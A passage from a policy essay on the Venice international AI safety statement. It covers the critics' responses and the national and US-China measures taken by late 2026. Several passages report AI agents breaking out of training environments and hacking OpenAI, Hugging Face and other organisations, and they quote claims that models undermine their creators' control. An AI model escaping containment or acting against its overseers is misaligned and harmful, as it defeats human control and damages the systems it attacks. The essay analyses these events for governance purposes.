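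*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large and lasting it would be, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, makes the more practical objection that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it "militarily existential".

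Even so, Amodei does not reject cooperation. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December 2026 that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. That is close to the signatories' position because it makes his support depend on verification.

The Chinese objection is that talk of safety can become a way to stop China from catching up. The World Internet Conference report criticises countries that seek an advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", and argues that such measures make others less willing to cooperate on safety. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, reports that Chinese officials have also pushed back against calls for a slowdown, but describes the wider technology and policy community as sceptical rather than opposed. The Venice statement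 does not mention export controls.

### Is the danger misdescribed?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but reached the opposite conclusion about the danger. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments. He replied that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the environments were "leaky and horribly designed". On this view, the cause was bad engineering, which better engineers can fix. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that in Seoul in October LeCun again dismissed the danger, calling an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI improves gradually, so no system will suddenly appear that can rule over people.

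Others share some of this view. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026) that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and does harm when it dominates public debate. The Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, published Archer's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) in its magazine.

LeCun is right that a preventable failure doesn't prove that a machine is uncontrollable. But some of the richest companies in the field did not prevent these failures, which is a reason to have outsiders inspect their work. He also said in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft. The signatories make much the same comparison when they ask for the kind of safety case that other dangerous industries use. If progress really is gradual, early-warning thresholds should work better, because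 a model would pass the warning level well before it reached a red line.

The remaining disagreement is about future systems. LeCun said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, but the Venice statement is about AI that surpasses human intelligence. *AI Pioneer Admits* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Bengio still held in June 2026 that developers were building systems they did not know how to control.

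Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different criticism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace set mostly by how fast people and organisations can change. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. The three want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that it can withstand an attack or a failure when one comes, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

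Their strongest point against the Venice statement is that they expect very capable models to remain widely available. If hundreds of groups have such models, a plan that needs every group to behave will fail, for the same reason that ten states at 95% were not enough. Resilience has another advantage they do not mention. A hospital that protects its own computers gets most of the benefit itself, so it has less reason to wait for others to pay.

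The signatories also ask for contingency plans and incident reporting, which are forms of resilience. Their long-term aim of preventing dangerous models is harder to reconcile with Kapoor and colleagues' view. Resilience would also help little against a system that people could no longer stop.

Some people think the focus on future catastrophe is a mistake. At a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, many participants, particularly from the Global South, said safety was first about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The Venice statement concentrates on catastrophes and covers almost none of these harms. This focus makes agreement among rivals easier but gives many countries less reason to join.

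### Is domestic law enough?

The international body proposed in Venice would start without the courts, inspectors and fines that governments already have. Governments of large markets can also impose rules on foreign companies that want to sell there. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). A month earlier, she had argued that the United States was arriving at similar protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, 2026).

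Virkkunen still sees a need for international rules alongside domestic law, however. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Virkkunen would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The same newsletter noted complaints in Europe that the Commission was enforcing the AI Act too slowly and with too few resources, so even an adequately written law may fall short if it is poorly enforced.

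President Trump's government opposes international regulation because it might hold back innovation. According to Uuk, Trump has also called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". His best argument is that rules are sure to have drawbacks now, while the catastrophe they are meant to prevent may never happen.

The signatories answer by pointing to lax rules abroad, and the World Internet Conference report agrees that no single country's rules can contain the risks. But national rules can lead to international ones. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national rules and became international later, and the Venice plan also starts with national authorities.

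### Is the statement too weak?

Other critics accept the danger and want faster action. The signatories do not ask the industry as a whole to slow down, and they leave a ban on catastrophically dangerous models to "the longer term". If capabilities improve faster than safety research, preparations may come too late even if governments carry them out well. Amodei calls for a slower pace for this reason.

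His proposal quickly found support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to bring AI companies together to discuss how governments could help (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Technology executives in Europe, including one from Anthropic who wanted global cooperation on regulation, made similar calls (Forsdick, 2026, *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*).

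A slowdown run by the companies themselves would be quicker than the Venice plan but easier to abandon. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. A binding treaty would deal with that problem, and the verified global freeze that Amodei later described would need something like a treaty. The signatories would probably reply that verification has to come first, and that their safety cases would already slow development to a limited extent.

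### Where the views part

Blomquist and colleagues discuss the Venice statement directly, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a source for their interest in verification. Amodei, LeCun, Jordan, Kapoor and colleagues, Virkkunen, Trump and the supporters of a slowdown seem to have addressed only its premises, not the statement itself. The debate they were part of became heated two years after the meeting.

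Their main differences are over numbers in the second example. The benefit of 14 depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. If a state thinks the danger is half as great, the benefit falls to 7, and spending 10 isn't worthwhile even with a partner it fully trusts. LeCun and the signatories could therefore agree on every detail of verification and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

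Amodei and the signatories agree that the danger is serious. The open questions between them are whether China and the United States can check each other well enough to get past 71%, and whether a secret lead would be so valuable that even good inspections could not remove the temptation to cheat. Better verification methods could settle some of this.

Whether domestic law is enough depends on how many states must act before anyone is safe. A country's own laws may provide most of the protection needed against a careless developer at home. They provide much less against a model that escapes from a laboratory abroad, and the signatories have the better argument about that danger.

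## What has been done about each proposal

By December 2026, most of the progress was national. The EU, California and China had binding rules for developers of AI models, but states had no joint emergency plan or global fund for safety research. The scientists behind the Venice statement had met twice more and shifted their focus to new dangers.

### The dialogues in Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue, on deception, took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, alongside the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. The scientists had worried in Venice that people might one day lose control of AI systems, and they now wrote that some existing systems already "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

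Two of their three requests largely repeat the Venice statement. They wanted developers to test models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification for global red lines. The third request, which was newer, was for "safe-by-design" systems, which developers make safe from the start instead of adding protections later. The emergency agreements and global funds do not appear in the summary IDAIS published. Two months later, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, there was no sign of an agreement.

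The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. This time the scientists wrote about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who might use AI to attack computer systems or design pathogens. They predicted that within a year people with "minimal capacity" would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. In the text that Tsinghua AIR reprinted, they asked leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, to build their own capacity to test models for such abilities. They also wanted these countries to share warnings of attacks and to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

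This is probably an easier request than the one from Venice. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a criminal gang to shut down its power grid, so each has a reason to warn the other. But the London group treated loss of control as a later danger and said cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it. Three months later, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without any criminal gang being involved.

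### Influence on governments

Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. The main official texts since then, including the UN's resolution on AI and the American and Chinese announcements of their 2026 talks, do not appear to cite any of the statements.

For China, the best evidence is that the scientists presented their texts to senior officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, and that Xi Jinping later used similar language. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US research institute, quotes both phrases. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, says it was Xi's first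 known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

However, Xi had already asked for early warning and emergency response in April 2025, and Chinese officials use the same terms for floods and epidemics. DigiChina's commentator also doubts that China's leaders share the scientists' worry. A day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone could hold that view without worrying that a model might copy itself.

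China's action plan on global AI governance is no better evidence. The government published it at the 2025 conference, within days of the Shanghai statement, so officials had probably finished drafting it before the scientists finished their statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that conference found detailed safety proposals in the plan but no clear way to carry them out.

The signatories probably had more influence than the statement. Two weeks after it came out, California's governor chose Cuéllar as one of three leaders of a study of advanced AI policy that helped shape the state's later law, SB 53. At about the same time, the European Commission named Bengio as one of the chairs who would draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both were obvious choices for these roles even without the statement.

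### Emergency preparedness

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created two permanent bodies on AI, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states met in Geneva for the Dialogue's first session in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and the panel's first report informed the talks. Neither body does what the Venice signatories wanted from an international body. The panel reviews evidence, and its remit excludes military AI. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither can order a response to an escaped model. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which states had nearly finished negotiating when the Venice group met.

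More has been done on registration, one of the three minimum measures in the Venice plan. Developers must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In China, companies must file generative AI services with the regulator before offering them to the public. No federal law in the United States requires anything similar, and no international body checks or connects the existing registers.

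China has also gained a partial counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. This coalition of existing institutions mainly represents the country in international discussions. In 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This falls short of the national authority proposed in the Venice statement.

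The incidents of summer 2026 showed how little joint preparation there was. In July a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts that models from Google and from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Washington and Beijing therefore both had incidents to report, but no dedicated channel for reporting them.

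On 20 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the proposal after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. During Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which otherwise differ little.

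Few details of the agreement were public by mid-November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was due that month, but it is unclear whether it took place.

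Even so, this is the closest that states have come to the emergency agreements. Bessent has said that later talks could cover protocols for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both dangers are close to the two in the Venice statement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires the two sides only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. That seems right, because a warning channel costs so little that a state risks almost nothing if it turns out to be the only one using it properly.

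The harder problem is getting people to use a fast line between governments. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok also note that the proposal has no role for companies, which is a serious gap because the developer will often be the first to know that a model has escaped. If the developer waits a month to tell its government, the line doesn't help much.

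Cooperation was limited even between allies. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

Two days later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published the open letter in that headline. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents that would eventually be public. They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first. The letter is narrower than the Venice statement because it concerns one kind of ability, but it is firmer about timing. Its signatories asked developers to adopt strict containment at once, without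 waiting for governments to agree. Hinton and Bengio were probably asking again because the body they requested in 2024 had not been created.

### Safety assurance

States have done more to regulate developers at home. The main rules and practices differ in how much of the Venice framework they cover.

| Rules | Safety plan or assessment | Incident reports | Outside checks | Power to stop a model |
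|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes | Yes | Usually, under the code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes | Yes, under general cybersecurity rules | By the regulator | Yes |
| US federal pre-release review | No general requirement | No general requirement | By the government | In practice |

The European Union's rules are the closest match. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. Before releasing a model, they must send the Commission a report on it, and they usually have to bring in independent evaluators. The code lists loss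 of control among the risks to assess. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to its models.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is weaker. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require outside audits. An earlier California bill would have, but the governor vetoed it the same month the Venice statement came out. SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

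China's main rules on generative AI date from the summer of 2023, before the first dialogue, so they cannot be a response to any of the statements. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public. The assessment is mostly about illegal and politically sensitive content, so a model that is able to copy itself could still pass.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but its government has acted without one. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls these measures a licensing system in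 practice. This goes further than the Venice statement, in which approval was optional. The signatories also wanted experts to base the decision on a safety case, whereas the Commerce Department relied on its powers over exports.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which Reuters reports has no formal enforcement mechanism. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. An audit requirement is meant to ensure that such checks don't depend on two competitors reaching a deal.

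Three major proposals in Congress would strengthen federal oversight. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would legally require approval before the release of an advanced model, whereas the Venice statement makes approval optional. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

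No developer appears to have published the kind of quantitative safety case that the signatories asked for. One of the nearest attempts is Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which argues that one of the company's models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. Anthropic asked outsiders to review the argument, but it expressed the overall risk in words, without a numerical limit.

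The break-ins of July 2026 make such a safety case harder to write. A developer could have argued that its model was safe because it ran in a sealed environment, but for several models that assumption would have been false. The October letter suggests that many scientists remain unconvinced. Failure rates calculated from tests in a sealed environment will mean little until developers can show that the containment works.

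### Research and verification

Scientists from rival countries have agreed on what to study. At a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere drew up the first Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, which produced *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). It lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's safety institute, among others. The organisers said they wanted governments and companies to invest enough for safety research to keep pace with capabilities, which implies they thought current spending was too low.

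The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is another joint effort. Bengio chairs it, and its many contributors include Russell, Yao, Zhang and Zeng. When it came out in February, Bengio told Transformer that several dangers had been only theoretical until the past year. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it reviews research rather than funding it. Governments had already commissioned the series at Bletchley, ten months before the Venice meeting.

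Verification is still mostly at the design stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for states to check on each other's large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection. Using several at once would help because a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat unnoticed. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attack. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so they could start sooner, although they would probably work less well in a country where informants fear prison.

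Chinese interest in this work continues. Dong wants scientists in China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project and to agree on what evidence a developer should provide before deployment. This would require funding but not a treaty.

The Global AI Safety and Verification Funds do not seem to exist. The Alignment Project is a similar but smaller fund that pays for research on keeping AI systems under control. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million ($20 million). Its backers include Canada's safety institute and several companies, but not China.

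No reliable figure exists for global spending on AI safety research, partly because companies do not clearly separate it from their other work. The organisers in Singapore expected AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, which would be roughly $500 billion or more. If safety research received $1 billion a year (an invented figure), that would be at most 0.2% of the total. Much of the investment goes on buildings and chips, so safety's share of research spending alone would be higher, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to reach the third that the Ditchley Park and Beijing groups wanted.

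The UN may soon have a global fund for AI, but for a different purpose than the Venice statement proposed. In July 2026 the Secretary-General said he would shortly present recommendations for a fund, according to UN News (2026). He also listed expanding AI capacity in developing countries as a priority, in line with the UN advisory body's earlier proposal.
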